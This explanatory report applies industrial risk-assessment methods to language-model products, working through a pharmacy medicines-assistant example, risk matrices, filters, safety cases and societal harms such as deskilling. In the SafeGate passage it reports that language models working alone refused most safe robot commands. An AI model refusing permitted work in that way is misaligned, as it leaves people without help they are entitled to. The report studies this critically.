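| The answer is wrong | Hazardous event | 2% | 100 |
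| The customer acts on it | Failure to avoid harm | 10% | 10 |
| The customer is seriously injured | Severity | 5% | 0.5 |

The probability of a serious injury per conversation is:

1/200 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million

With 12 million conversations a year, the team should expect about six serious injuries. If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻⁶, or 99.8%.

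The team puts a serious injury to one customer in severity category 3. The probability level then depends on what the team counts:

| Question | Probability | Index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this conversation lead to a serious injury? | 5 in 10 million | 3E | Acceptable with review |
| Will this question about combining medicines lead to one? | 1 in 10,000 | 3D | Acceptable with review |
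| Will any conversation today lead to one? | 1.6% | 3B | Undesirable |
| Will any conversation this year lead to one? | 99.8% | 3A | Unacceptable |

The assistant and its users are the same in every row. The Department of Defense leaves the choice of unit open, and its suggestions include missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. Six injuries a year could also be rated 3C, because under the department's verbal descriptions an event that "will occur several times" across a whole fleet of products is only Occasional.

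The same ambiguity affects EU law, because the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm without specifying how to calculate either. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare the problem to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it rains for 40% of the day, in which case rain is almost certain. Likewise, a single interaction with an AI system may have a tiny chance of causing harm even when harm is likely to occur at some point during the year.

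Companies have an incentive to choose the lower figure. The AI Act lets providers of some listed systems avoid the high-risk rules if they judge that their system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the danger that companies will understate risk. A company could also lower its estimate of a probability by recording few harms and counting only those. The pharmacy chain could do this by accident, because it rarely learns what happens to customers after they close the app. Gasiola and colleagues recommend calculating the probability in several ways and note that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of the plausible range.

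The per-conversation figure helps a customer decide whether to ask a question, but the chain and its regulator need the yearly total. Because the yearly probability rises with the number of users, almost any large health service would reach level A. The chain's human pharmacists probably cause at least one serious injury a year too, which wouldn't justify closing every pharmacy. It is fairer to compare the assistant with whatever customers would otherwise use. If pharmacists answering the same 60,000 questions a year would cause four serious injuries, the assistant adds two more a year.

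The average also hides differences between customers. Suppose one in ten of those who act on a wrong answer has weak kidneys, and 32% of them are seriously injured, compared with 2% of everyone else. The overall share is still 5%, but nearly four of the six injuries are among customers with weak kidneys, so the team should estimate their risk separately.

Following ISO's advice to consider a range of outcomes also changes the result. About 120 customers a year act on a wrong answer. If one in 1,000 of them dies, the chain should expect about one death every eight years. That is an 11% chance of a death in any one year, which makes the index 1A. If 40% get an upset stomach, 48 people a year are affected and the index is 4A, which is acceptable with review. If the team rated only the most common outcome, it would miss the most serious risk.

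### How much testing it takes

The team can measure the first two shares in its calculation. It can use the chain's logs to count the customers who ask about combining medicines, and pharmacists can check a sample of the answers. If they find 20 wrong answers in 1,000, the true share is probably between about 1% and 3%. The other two shares are harder to measure because they depend on what customers do and what happens to their health. If each of the four shares could be half or double the team's figure, the yearly total could range from 0.4 to 96 injuries, though all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

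The team might prefer direct evidence that the rate of injury is no higher than 5 in 10 million. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n trials without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to about 5% when np = 3. So after n trials without harm, the team can be 95% confident that:

p is less than about 3/n

To get this down to 5 in 10 million, the team needs 3 ÷ 0.0000005 = 6 million trials without a serious injury. The assistant takes six months to have that many conversations. By then, the chain's six-month risk assessment will have expired, and the chain may have replaced the model. The trials would also involve real customers, about three of whom would suffer serious injuries if the rate were 5 in 10 million.

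Testing the answers before launch is safer and needs fewer trials. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers about combining medicines are wrong, the team needs 30,000 answers without an error. A pharmacist would need 500 hours to check them at one a minute. If one answer were wrong, the team would need about 47,000 in total. The test would still not measure how many customers act on a wrong answer.

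The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble customers' real questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test can fail to meet these assumptions. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on four runs each, or 16 times in all, their average success rate was 85.8%. Differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

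GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong on nearly every run, so repeating its other questions would have revealed little. If it had instead had an independent 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It actually did so 92.4% of the time. Across all the models, however, about half of the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

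Success on one question was also weak evidence about its variants. For the 12 best models, most groups of four variants that had any errors had them on only one variant, so an assistant that answers correctly about ibuprofen and naproxen might fail when a customer uses a brand name. Asking 300 questions 100 times each gives the pharmacy team 30,000 answers, but far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. The team also can't rely on its own sense of difficulty to choose the questions, because Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people got wrong most often tended to be easier for the models.

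The percentages themselves don't apply to the medicines assistant. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which the assistant doesn't accept.

### Problems with risk matrices

A team loses information when it converts its estimates into a code, even if the estimates are good. The decision table used for Codex is a risk matrix, a common tool in industry and government. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

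One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating. Probability level D in MIL-STD-882E runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. For 12 million conversations a year, that range covers anything from 12 to nearly 12,000 injuries, all rated 3D.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one hazard causes a category 3 injury in 9 out of every 10,000 conversations, and another causes a category 2 injury in 2 out of every million. The first is rated 3D, which is acceptable with review, and the second is rated 2D, which is undesirable. In a year with 12 million conversations, the first would cause 10,800 injuries and the second 24. This ranking is correct only if a category 2 injury is more than 450 times as bad as a category 3 injury, but the military standard's dollar thresholds for the two categories differ by a factor of ten.

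Cox showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Medicines follow this pattern, since they often cause upset stomachs and rarely cause deaths. Cox also points out that severity categories can't be objective when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

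A defender could reply that a matrix makes a team consider every hazard and shows who has to approve the serious ones. This fits ISO's emphasis on discipline over precision. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them, but found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. The pharmacy team could avoid some of the problems by writing the expected number of injuries a year, with its range of uncertainty, beside each code.

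### Strategies that need no probabilities

For software, the Department of Defense combines the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has, rather than relying on severity and probability alone, because past data can't supply a reliable failure rate. Software that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene is in the top category of control, while software that needs a person or another system to complete its commands ranks lower. The combination determines how much design, analysis and testing the software needs, but not whether its risk is acceptable. By this reasoning, an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines on its own needs more rigorous work than one whose answers a pharmacist approves first.

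Gasiola and colleagues describe another option, a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor starts with severity and estimates probability only for harms above a certain severity threshold. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way. For example, it generally prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, regardless of how probable the harm is in each case. Multiplying severity by probability, by contrast, could make a terrible but very unlikely harm look minor. The pharmacy team could apply the severity-first approach by dealing with dangerous drug combinations before it knows how many customers act on wrong answers.

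Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, go further and collect more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities. They start from the standard formula for total risk:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here f is how often an event happens in a year, c is the damage it does each time, and the sum covers every possible event. Gutfraind and Bier consider this calculation impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the events or estimate their frequencies well, and attackers change their methods in response to defences. Some researchers are nonetheless adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

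The strategies come from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and finance, and fall into five overlapping categories:

- **Structural strategies** make a system robust, for example through safety margins or several layers of defence. Lift engineers allow for much heavier loads than they expect, so they don't need to know exactly how people will use the lift.
- **Reactive strategies** detect trouble early and contain it.
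- **Formal strategies** include HAZOP, fault trees and checklists.
- **Strategies against adversaries** include deception and randomization, which make a defence harder to predict.
- **Multi-stage strategies** spread decisions over time. The pharmacy chain might first offer its assistant to customers of ten shops.

Gutfraind and Bier cite a study that applied their catalogue to reducing false statements from a system that combines a language model with a knowledge base. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the project had already considered or used another 31%. These figures suggest that the catalogue can prompt useful ideas, but they don't measure how many false statements those ideas prevented.

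Adding more safety strategies doesn't always make a system safer. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They also expect probabilistic methods to become more useful, and perhaps more cost-effective, as data accumulate.

A team with a limited budget still needs some idea of how often harm will occur. Checking every answer about combining medicines against a published list of interactions is cheap, so the pharmacy chain can justify it whether it expects two injuries a year or twenty. Paying pharmacists to work through the night is expensive, and the chain can't tell whether that is the best use of the money without a rough estimate of how many injuries it would prevent.

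## Reducing the risk and judging what remains

Once a team knows which risks are too high, it must choose protective measures. ISO requires a machine's designer to try them in a fixed order, called the three-step method. The designer first tries to make the machine itself safer, for example by giving a robot arm that handles hot bolts a weaker motor, rounded edges, and gaps too narrow for a hand to enter. If that isn't practicable or isn't enough, the designer adds safeguards, such as a fence or a light curtain that stops the arm when someone breaks its beam. Warnings, instructions and training requirements come last and address the remaining risk.

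The order matters because only a change to the design can eliminate a hazard. ISO also expects built-in measures to keep working, whereas experience shows that good safeguards can fail, that people defeat them, and that users may not follow instructions. For example, a weak motor still limits a robot's force after a technician has propped open the gate in the safety fence. ISO therefore forbids substituting warnings for a safer design or for safeguards.

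### The three steps for a language model

The most dependable design measures for a language model take functions away from it. The pharmacy chain could stop its medicines assistant from writing answers about combining medicines. The model would only identify the two medicines in the question. Ordinary software would look up the pair in a list, and the app would show a sentence written by a pharmacist. The model might still mistake one medicine for another, but it could no longer make up a reassurance.

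Choices about training data are also design measures, but they give less protection than fitting a robot with a motor too weak to injure anyone. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model further on carefully chosen examples. This makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, and later training can undo the effect.

Safeguards include filters, automatic checks and human review. Human review is practical only after designers have used the chain to narrow down which conversations need it. At one minute per answer, pharmacists would need almost 17,000 hours a month to review all 1,000,000 conversations, but only 83 hours for the 5,000 about combining medicines. Even then, ISO tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on people's attention. If 98% of the answers are right, a pharmacist will approve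 about 49 for each one that needs correcting, and may stop reading closely.

ISO's rules on information are stricter than those most chatbots follow. A sign may not read only "Danger", so by the same rule a chatbot couldn't just show "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. A useful warning would name the medicines and the people at risk. Instructions also may not exclude uses that people would reasonably expect from the product's name and description, so the chain couldn't offer a "medicines assistant" and then tell customers not to use it for advice about medicines.

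### OpenAI's controls for Codex

Khlaaf and colleagues listed possible controls for Codex and sorted them by how soon a developer could apply them. The table groups the main controls by ISO's three steps instead.

| Step | Feasible at once | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Check the quality and balance of the training data | Remove code libraries for deepfakes and surveillance from the training data; fine-tune on a small, curated set of examples; train the model to ask about unclear requests |
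| Safeguards | Limit the number of requests; block harmful output; run code-analysis tools on suggestions; add delays so that programmers review them | Train classifiers to recognise malicious requests |
| Information | Document the model's limits and the expertise a user needs; highlight generated code | None |

Most of the measures that developers could apply immediately were safeguards or information, while most of the design changes were research problems or needed large resources. A developer short of time would therefore tend to follow ISO's order in reverse. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the quick measures were not matched to the most severe risks.

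They also describe the effect of each control on the hazard risk index as an open question. In their sample table, limiting requests and the generation of helper functions changes the rating for weapons software from 1E to 3E, which means the expected harm drops from catastrophic to major while its probability stays the same. This is odd, since making it slower to get code for a weapon should make the weapon less likely rather than less deadly. The decision is "acceptable with management review" for both ratings.

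### What a filter achieves

The pharmacy chain can measure its controls because it can count wrong answers. Without any, it expects about six serious injuries a year from wrong answers about combining medicines. Suppose it adds a filter that compares each draft answer with a published list of interactions and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the answers it misses are no more dangerous than those it catches, the expected number of injuries is:

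6 × (1 − 0.80) = 1.2 a year

The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹·², or 70%. To get that below 10%, the filter would have to catch more than 98% of wrong answers.

A second filter that also catches 80% would reduce the expected number of injuries to 0.24 a year and the chance of at least one to 21%, but only if the two filters' misses are unrelated. If both use the same list, they will miss the same combinations, and the second may add nothing. ISO calls this a common cause failure, and its draft revision of the standard says such failures make duplicate safeguards less effective.

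The filter could also catch 80% of wrong answers overall while missing many of the most dangerous ones. The list covers pairs of medicines, so the filter may overlook answers that are wrong only for people with weak kidneys, who suffer nearly four of the six expected injuries. If it catches half of the wrong answers given to them and 83% of the others, it still catches 80% overall, but the expected number of injuries falls only to about 2.3, of which 1.9 are among customers with weak kidneys. The chain therefore needs to test the filter separately for this group.

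### A safety gate for robots

Engineers have also put safeguards of this kind around language models that control robots. Obi and colleagues built a checkpoint called SafeGate, in which a language model lists a command's hazards and any missing facts. The system then matches each hazard to a human-written template that contains the conditions for preventing it.

SafeGate uses fixed rules to decide on each command. It rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. It holds a command back if a critical fact is missing or no template fits the hazard. For example, when a robot is told to take a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, the bottle's contents may be unknown. SafeGate authorises all other commands and combines the templates' conditions into a contract for the task.

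A planner, which may be another language model, then writes the robot's plan. Before the robot moves, software steps through the plan and checks every predicted state against the contract. If repeated repairs don't fix a violation, SafeGate rejects the command. It keeps checking while the robot works. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't override the halt.

Obi and colleagues compared the decisions on 230 commands with those made by two existing robot safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and by two language models working alone.

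| System | Unsafe commands authorised, out of 100 | Safe commands authorised, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o alone came from the templates, rules and structured questions. The models working alone were safe mainly because they blocked so much, and people would soon try to bypass a gate that stops half of all harmless requests.

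SafeGate authorised none of the unsafe commands, but with only 100 of them, the true rate of authorising such commands could still be as high as about 3%. It held back only 28% of the ambiguous commands, which made up the rest of the test, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. The 230 commands tested only the decision to authorise, which comes before any plan exists. In a separate test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but a system that refused everything would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from a real robot for the plan checks and the monitoring, so the benefit of those later stages is still unmeasured.

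### Conventional safety functions around AI

Another approach is to keep AI out of the safeguard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. It deals only with safeguards and offers no method for using AI in safer design or in information for users.

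Suppose a language model plans the robot arm's movements and a conventional light curtain cuts the power when someone reaches in. The curtain works the same way whether or not the plan was sensible. ISO/IEC assigns AI to usage level D, the lowest, if it is separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it. AI that can affect the function indirectly, for instance by changing how often the curtain has to act, belongs at level C. Level A is for AI within the safety-related system itself.

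The medicines assistant has no equally simple safeguard. The closest equivalent is ordinary software that looks up pairs of medicines, but this software must first find their names in a sentence, and it cannot detect weak kidneys. If a language model extracts the names, the safeguard depends on the same kind of system it is supposed to check.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, although courts may treat it as evidence of good practice. Ladkin also objects that the report describes AI as a store of knowledge that other software queries. That description doesn't fit an experimental NASA fighter jet whose neural network adjusted the flight controls. The objection suggests that the report would suit an assistant that answers questions better than one that acts on its own, though Ladkin's paper isn't about language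 models.

ISO/IEC is developing TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*, a series of specifications on the same subject. The proposed scope of Part 2 keeps the option of using conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

### An emergency stop for advice

Many machines also have an emergency stop. ISO requires it to be easy to see and reach, and to work with a single human action. It must stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating another. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

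The chain can give its staff a switch that turns off the assistant, or just its answers about combining medicines. The switched-off app should still show the emergency number, because someone may open it after an overdose and hiding the number would create a new danger. The switch is less effective than the stop button on a robot arm. A worker can see the arm swing the wrong way and press the button, but a customer who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to want the assistant turned off. The switch also stops only future answers, so it doesn't protect customers who have already read a wrong one.

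Suppose an update makes 20% of the answers about combining medicines wrong, the filter doesn't detect the errors, and the chain notices after nine days. By then customers have asked about 1,500 such questions and received 300 wrong answers. At the usual rates, 30 people act on those answers and 1.5 are seriously injured, which is more than the chain expects in a year with a working filter.

The chain therefore needs something like a product recall as well as a switch. It has to find the customers who received the wrong answers and warn those who have not yet taken the medicines. That requires a record of who asked what, which makes a leak of customers' health information more harmful. ISO requires protective measures to be compatible with one another, so the chain has to compromise, for example by keeping contact details separately and deleting them after a month.

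### How low is low enough

Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing controls by the ALARP principle, which holds that residual risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer weighs the safety a measure would add against its cost. Under British health and safety law, a company can generally refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose the filter costs £60,000 a year. It prevents 4.8 serious injuries, at £12,500 each, so the chain could hardly justify leaving the filter out. Employing pharmacists through the night costs £400,000 and prevents another 0.4 injuries, at £1 million each. If the chain values preventing a serious injury at £200,000, the cost is five times the benefit. British law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so someone has to judge whether this one is. The chain should also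 count everything else night pharmacists would do, including helping customers who have taken an overdose, because a measure can look too expensive for each hazard separately and still be worth its cost for all of them together.

ISO notes that an acceptable design may no longer be justifiable once improved technology makes an equivalent machine with lower risk possible. Language models improve much faster than robot arms, so the chain may have to reconsider its choice of model every few months.

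Someone also has to accept the risk that remains. ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from what remains after the user has added their own. For a factory robot, the user is often an employer who can train staff, supervise them and issue gloves. The pharmacy chain is in a similar position, and it needs the company that developed its model to tell it what the model does badly. But the chain's customers are members of the public, who have no employer to add protection.

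The Codex analysis left the decision on "undesirable" risks to upper management. Managers can accept a financial risk on their company's behalf, but here they would be accepting injuries to customers. Tapping "I agree" is poor evidence that customers consent to this risk if they have never seen the estimate of 1.2 injuries a year or don't know that their kidneys are weak.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says developers should justify how benefits and residual risks are shared among everyone affected. It rules out arrangements in which a group bears risk and gets no benefit. The neighbour who hears the assistant's advice second-hand may be close to being in such a group. Customers with weak kidneys benefit, but they bear most of the risk. The chain could consult them before accepting that risk, or have the app ask about kidney disease and send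 those customers to a pharmacist.

### How controls decay

Controls can become less effective without anyone removing them. Suppose the chain installs a better model that gives half as many wrong answers about combining medicines, so the expected number of injuries before filtering falls from six a year to three. But its mistakes are worded differently, and the filter now catches only 50% of them. That leaves 1.5 expected injuries a year, compared with 1.2 with the old model, so the chain has to retest the model and the filter together.

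A new tool can let content bypass an existing control. If the assistant gains web search and shows extracts from websites directly, a filter that checks only the model's own sentences will miss them. ISO's draft has a new section on remote software updates, and under the draft a user who makes a safety-relevant modification can count as the designer. By that reasoning, a chain that adds web search takes on the designer's duty to assess the change.

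A safeguard may also cover only some interfaces. Suppose a fifth of the questions come from tablets in the shops that connect to the model without the filter. Those questions lead to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 injuries a year, and the other four-fifths lead to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The tablets therefore account for more than half of the injuries, and a test of the app alone would not reveal this.

The same gap can exist between a developer's public chatbot and the interface it sells to other companies. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. If a developer corrected these problems with a filter in its own chatbot, another company's voting guide built on the same model could still have them. That company has to test its own product because it can't assume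 the public chatbot's protections carry over.

### The safety case

The results of the procedure can go into a safety case. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted them after their own disasters. Regulators set the safety goals, and the companies, which know their systems best, have to show how they meet them.

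The pharmacy chain's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough for adults asking about non-prescription medicines in the app. It then has to support several narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stays within its limits | Tests of the filter for questions about children | Parents can leave out the child's age |
| The team has found the important hazards | Records of the workshops, the STPA analysis and its safety requirements | Nobody can show that the list is complete |
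| Wrong answers about combining medicines rarely cause injury | Pharmacists' checks and the estimate of 1.2 injuries a year | The chain is guessing how many customers act on an answer |
| The controls keep working | Tests after every update, in every interface | The model may change between tests |
| The remaining risk is fairly shared | Separate results for customers with weak kidneys | Some of them don't know that they are at risk |

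Habli and colleagues would attach a separate argument to claims like the second, explaining why anyone should be confident in the list of hazards. They also distinguish this kind of case from the ones developers have begun to write for their most advanced models. A developer's case addresses whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, without considering any particular product. The chain can use such a case as evidence about the model, but the case won't cover questions about ibuprofen.

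Safety cases have a mixed record. A review after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how they can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. Companies and regulators have adopted them largely because the idea seems sound.

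One way to keep a safety case from existing only on paper is to state in advance what would prove it wrong. Software often can't tell whether an AI system's output is correct while the system is running, so the chain has pharmacists check 1,000 delivered answers about combining medicines each month. If the filter is working, about four should be wrong. The chain could commit to switching these answers off if the pharmacists find ten or more errors. With a working filter, that would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 100. If the filter stopped working altogether, about 20 answers would be wrong, and the check would almost certainly detect the failure.

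## Harms that do not fit the procedure

The pharmacy chain's monthly check can show whether its medicines assistant is giving wrong answers. It would not show that customers had stopped asking pharmacists for advice, which could happen even if every answer were right. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, discuss harms that develop through repeated use, without any single clearly harmful event. In their example, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but after many conversations the person may find it harder to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and have no evidence of how often it happens.

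Other harms build up across a population. If a million people each rely slightly less on a local newspaper, none of them is injured, but the newspaper may close.

### What the procedure needs

A safety engineer can take a hazard through the whole procedure most easily when seven conditions hold, as they do for a robot arm that handles hot bolts:

1. The system has boundaries, so the engineer knows what to examine.
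2. The hazard has an identifiable source, such as a hot bolt.
3. Particular people are exposed to it.
4. An event turns the exposure into harm, such as the arm restarting by itself.
5. An investigator can trace the harm back to its cause.
6. People roughly agree how severe the harm is.
7. Somebody is able to control the hazard.

The standards don't list these conditions, but their steps depend on them. A designer can't set limits without boundaries, or estimate risk without some idea of severity. A hazard can fail one condition and still be manageable. Hearing loss, for example, has no single harmful event, so engineers work out how much noise each worker receives. The procedure becomes much less useful when several conditions fail at once.

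### Nine kinds of harm

The table applies the seven conditions to nine kinds of harm that people attribute to language models and other AI systems.

| Harm | Example | Fit | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A customer takes two medicines that the assistant wrongly called safe together | Fits | Little, although the chain may never hear about the injury |
| Discrimination in decisions | A hiring program rejects more applicants from one ethnic group | Fits | One rejection may reveal nothing, so analysts have to compare groups |
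| Demeaning portrayal of groups | A chatbot's stories keep casting immigrants as criminals | Fits in part | Agreed severity; a clear limit on who is exposed |
| Overreliance and loss of skill | A trainee pharmacist never learns to check a dose unaided | Fits in part | A harmful event |
| Persuasion at scale | A chatbot steers millions of users towards one policy | Fits in part | Agreed severity; an independent controller, if the company intends the effect |
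| Job loss | A pharmacy chain employs fewer pharmacists | Fits in part | A single cause; agreed severity; control by the people who build the product |
| Growing sameness of writing and opinion | Students' essays reach increasingly similar conclusions | Fits poorly | A particular exposed person; an event; agreed severity |
| Decline of shared information sources | A patients' forum closes because people ask chatbots instead | Fits poorly | Boundaries; a traceable cause; a controller |
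| Concentration of power | Hospitals, schools and newspapers all depend on a few AI companies | Fits poorly | Boundaries; an event; agreed severity; an independent controller |

Discrimination by a hiring program fits the procedure fairly well, even though it is a social harm. A rejected applicant is an identifiable person, the rejection has a date, and the employer can change or switch off the program. The law also gives some guidance on severity. A demeaning portrayal by a chatbot is harder to assess because it can harm people who never use the chatbot by changing what others think of them. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) calls this a representational harm, which reproduces unjust social hierarchies, and distinguishes it from an allocative harm, which is an unfair distribution of resources. It argues that regulators are wrong to treat representational harm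 as a "minimal" risk.

Job loss partly fits the procedure. A redundancy has a date and a victim, but the employer may have had several reasons for it, and other people may benefit from lower prices. When a shared information source declines, even the list of victims is incomplete. If a local newspaper closes, its readers lose a source of news, and the whole town may lose the only reporter who attended council meetings. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how the collective harm from systemic risks can exceed the sum of the individual harms.

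Companies also face less pressure over harm with no particular victim. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 AI incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, notes that harms to the public at large rarely give any individual a legal claim. Companies might therefore disclose discrimination and privacy risks more often than harms to social systems, and the findings partly supported this. The study could not establish whether the social harms posed no material financial risk or whether companies left out risks they should have disclosed.

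### The mismatch in the Codex tables

Khlaaf and colleagues included several of these harms in their 2022 analysis of Codex. Their definition of direct harm covers "the erosion of social & democratic structures", and their examples of consequential error include damage to the information environment that people rely on for personal, political and medical decisions. They also listed economic hazards, including the displacement of some programming jobs and concentration of power.

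Their severity scale doesn't match these concerns. Apart from environmental damage and loss of the system, it ranks harms mainly by death, disability, injury and the number of people affected. An analyst who tried to use it for the social harms would run into a different problem with each one:

- Erosion of democratic structures is a direct harm, and the scale puts direct harm in category 1. Read literally, this makes the slightest erosion as severe as a death.
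- Damage to the information environment is a consequential error, which belongs in category 2 if it affects many individuals and category 3 if it affects a few. The analyst can count people with false beliefs but can't record that a town has lost its only reliable source of news.
- Job loss doesn't clearly match any of the four defined losses, and the severity scale doesn't mention it.

The three entries in the sample risk table offer little help, since none concerns democracy, shared information or jobs. In one entry, the researchers put biased code that misgenders people in category 2, even though the entry mentions no injuries and the category's definition refers to discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital. Presumably they considered the harm serious and chose the nearest category.

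The same scale grades environmental damage by its extent and whether it is reversible, without counting victims. An analyst could grade damage to an information source in a similar way, from a temporary drop in a forum's activity to the permanent loss of the only local newspaper. The analyst would still need evidence that the AI system caused the damage.

Gasiola and colleagues explain why a more precise scale is difficult. Analysts often convert different harms into money to compare them, and courts sometimes do the same. An EU court, for example, ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But no comparable figure exists for harm to democracy or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead, possibly with a rough scale from low to very high. This would help a regulator compare two serious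 harms, but analysts can't add ranks together, so a ranking wouldn't show whether a million slight harms are worse than ten serious ones.

### Loss of skill

Researchers can study loss of skill in experiments by giving some people AI assistance, taking it away and testing everyone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5, which already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

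Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In a second experiment, they screened participants with a test before the assistance began. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the assisted group solving 71% and the others 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

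How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who said they asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The experiments are good evidence of a short-term effect but little evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

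*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that found no significant harm from access to an assistant. The assistant gave complete solutions only when people explicitly asked. Feedback that prompted people to think about their own learning reduced these requests and improved their later unaided performance. This suggests developers can control at least part of the hazard through design.

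Evidence from medicine is also mixed, although it concerns software that recognises polyps in bowel images, not language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

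Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used it and 30.0% after they stopped. This study had no separate control group either, and three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The results make a large, general loss of skill less likely but don't rule out a modest one.

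Loss of skill therefore meets most of the seven conditions. Researchers can identify the people exposed and measure the effect, and developers can change the product. No single event marks the loss, but this matters less once a team measures performance over time. Severity depends on whether people will need the skill. Few people need to work out fractions by hand, but a pharmacist who takes over from the assistant during an outage has to be able to check a dose.

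### Sameness of writing and opinion

A language model can help individual writers while making the writing of the group worse. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites research by Doshi and Hauser in which a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. An analyst who assessed each story on its own would not identify this hazard.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for effects on meaning as well as style. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. Essays by people who used the model heavily were nearly 70% more likely to remain neutral. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for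 them.

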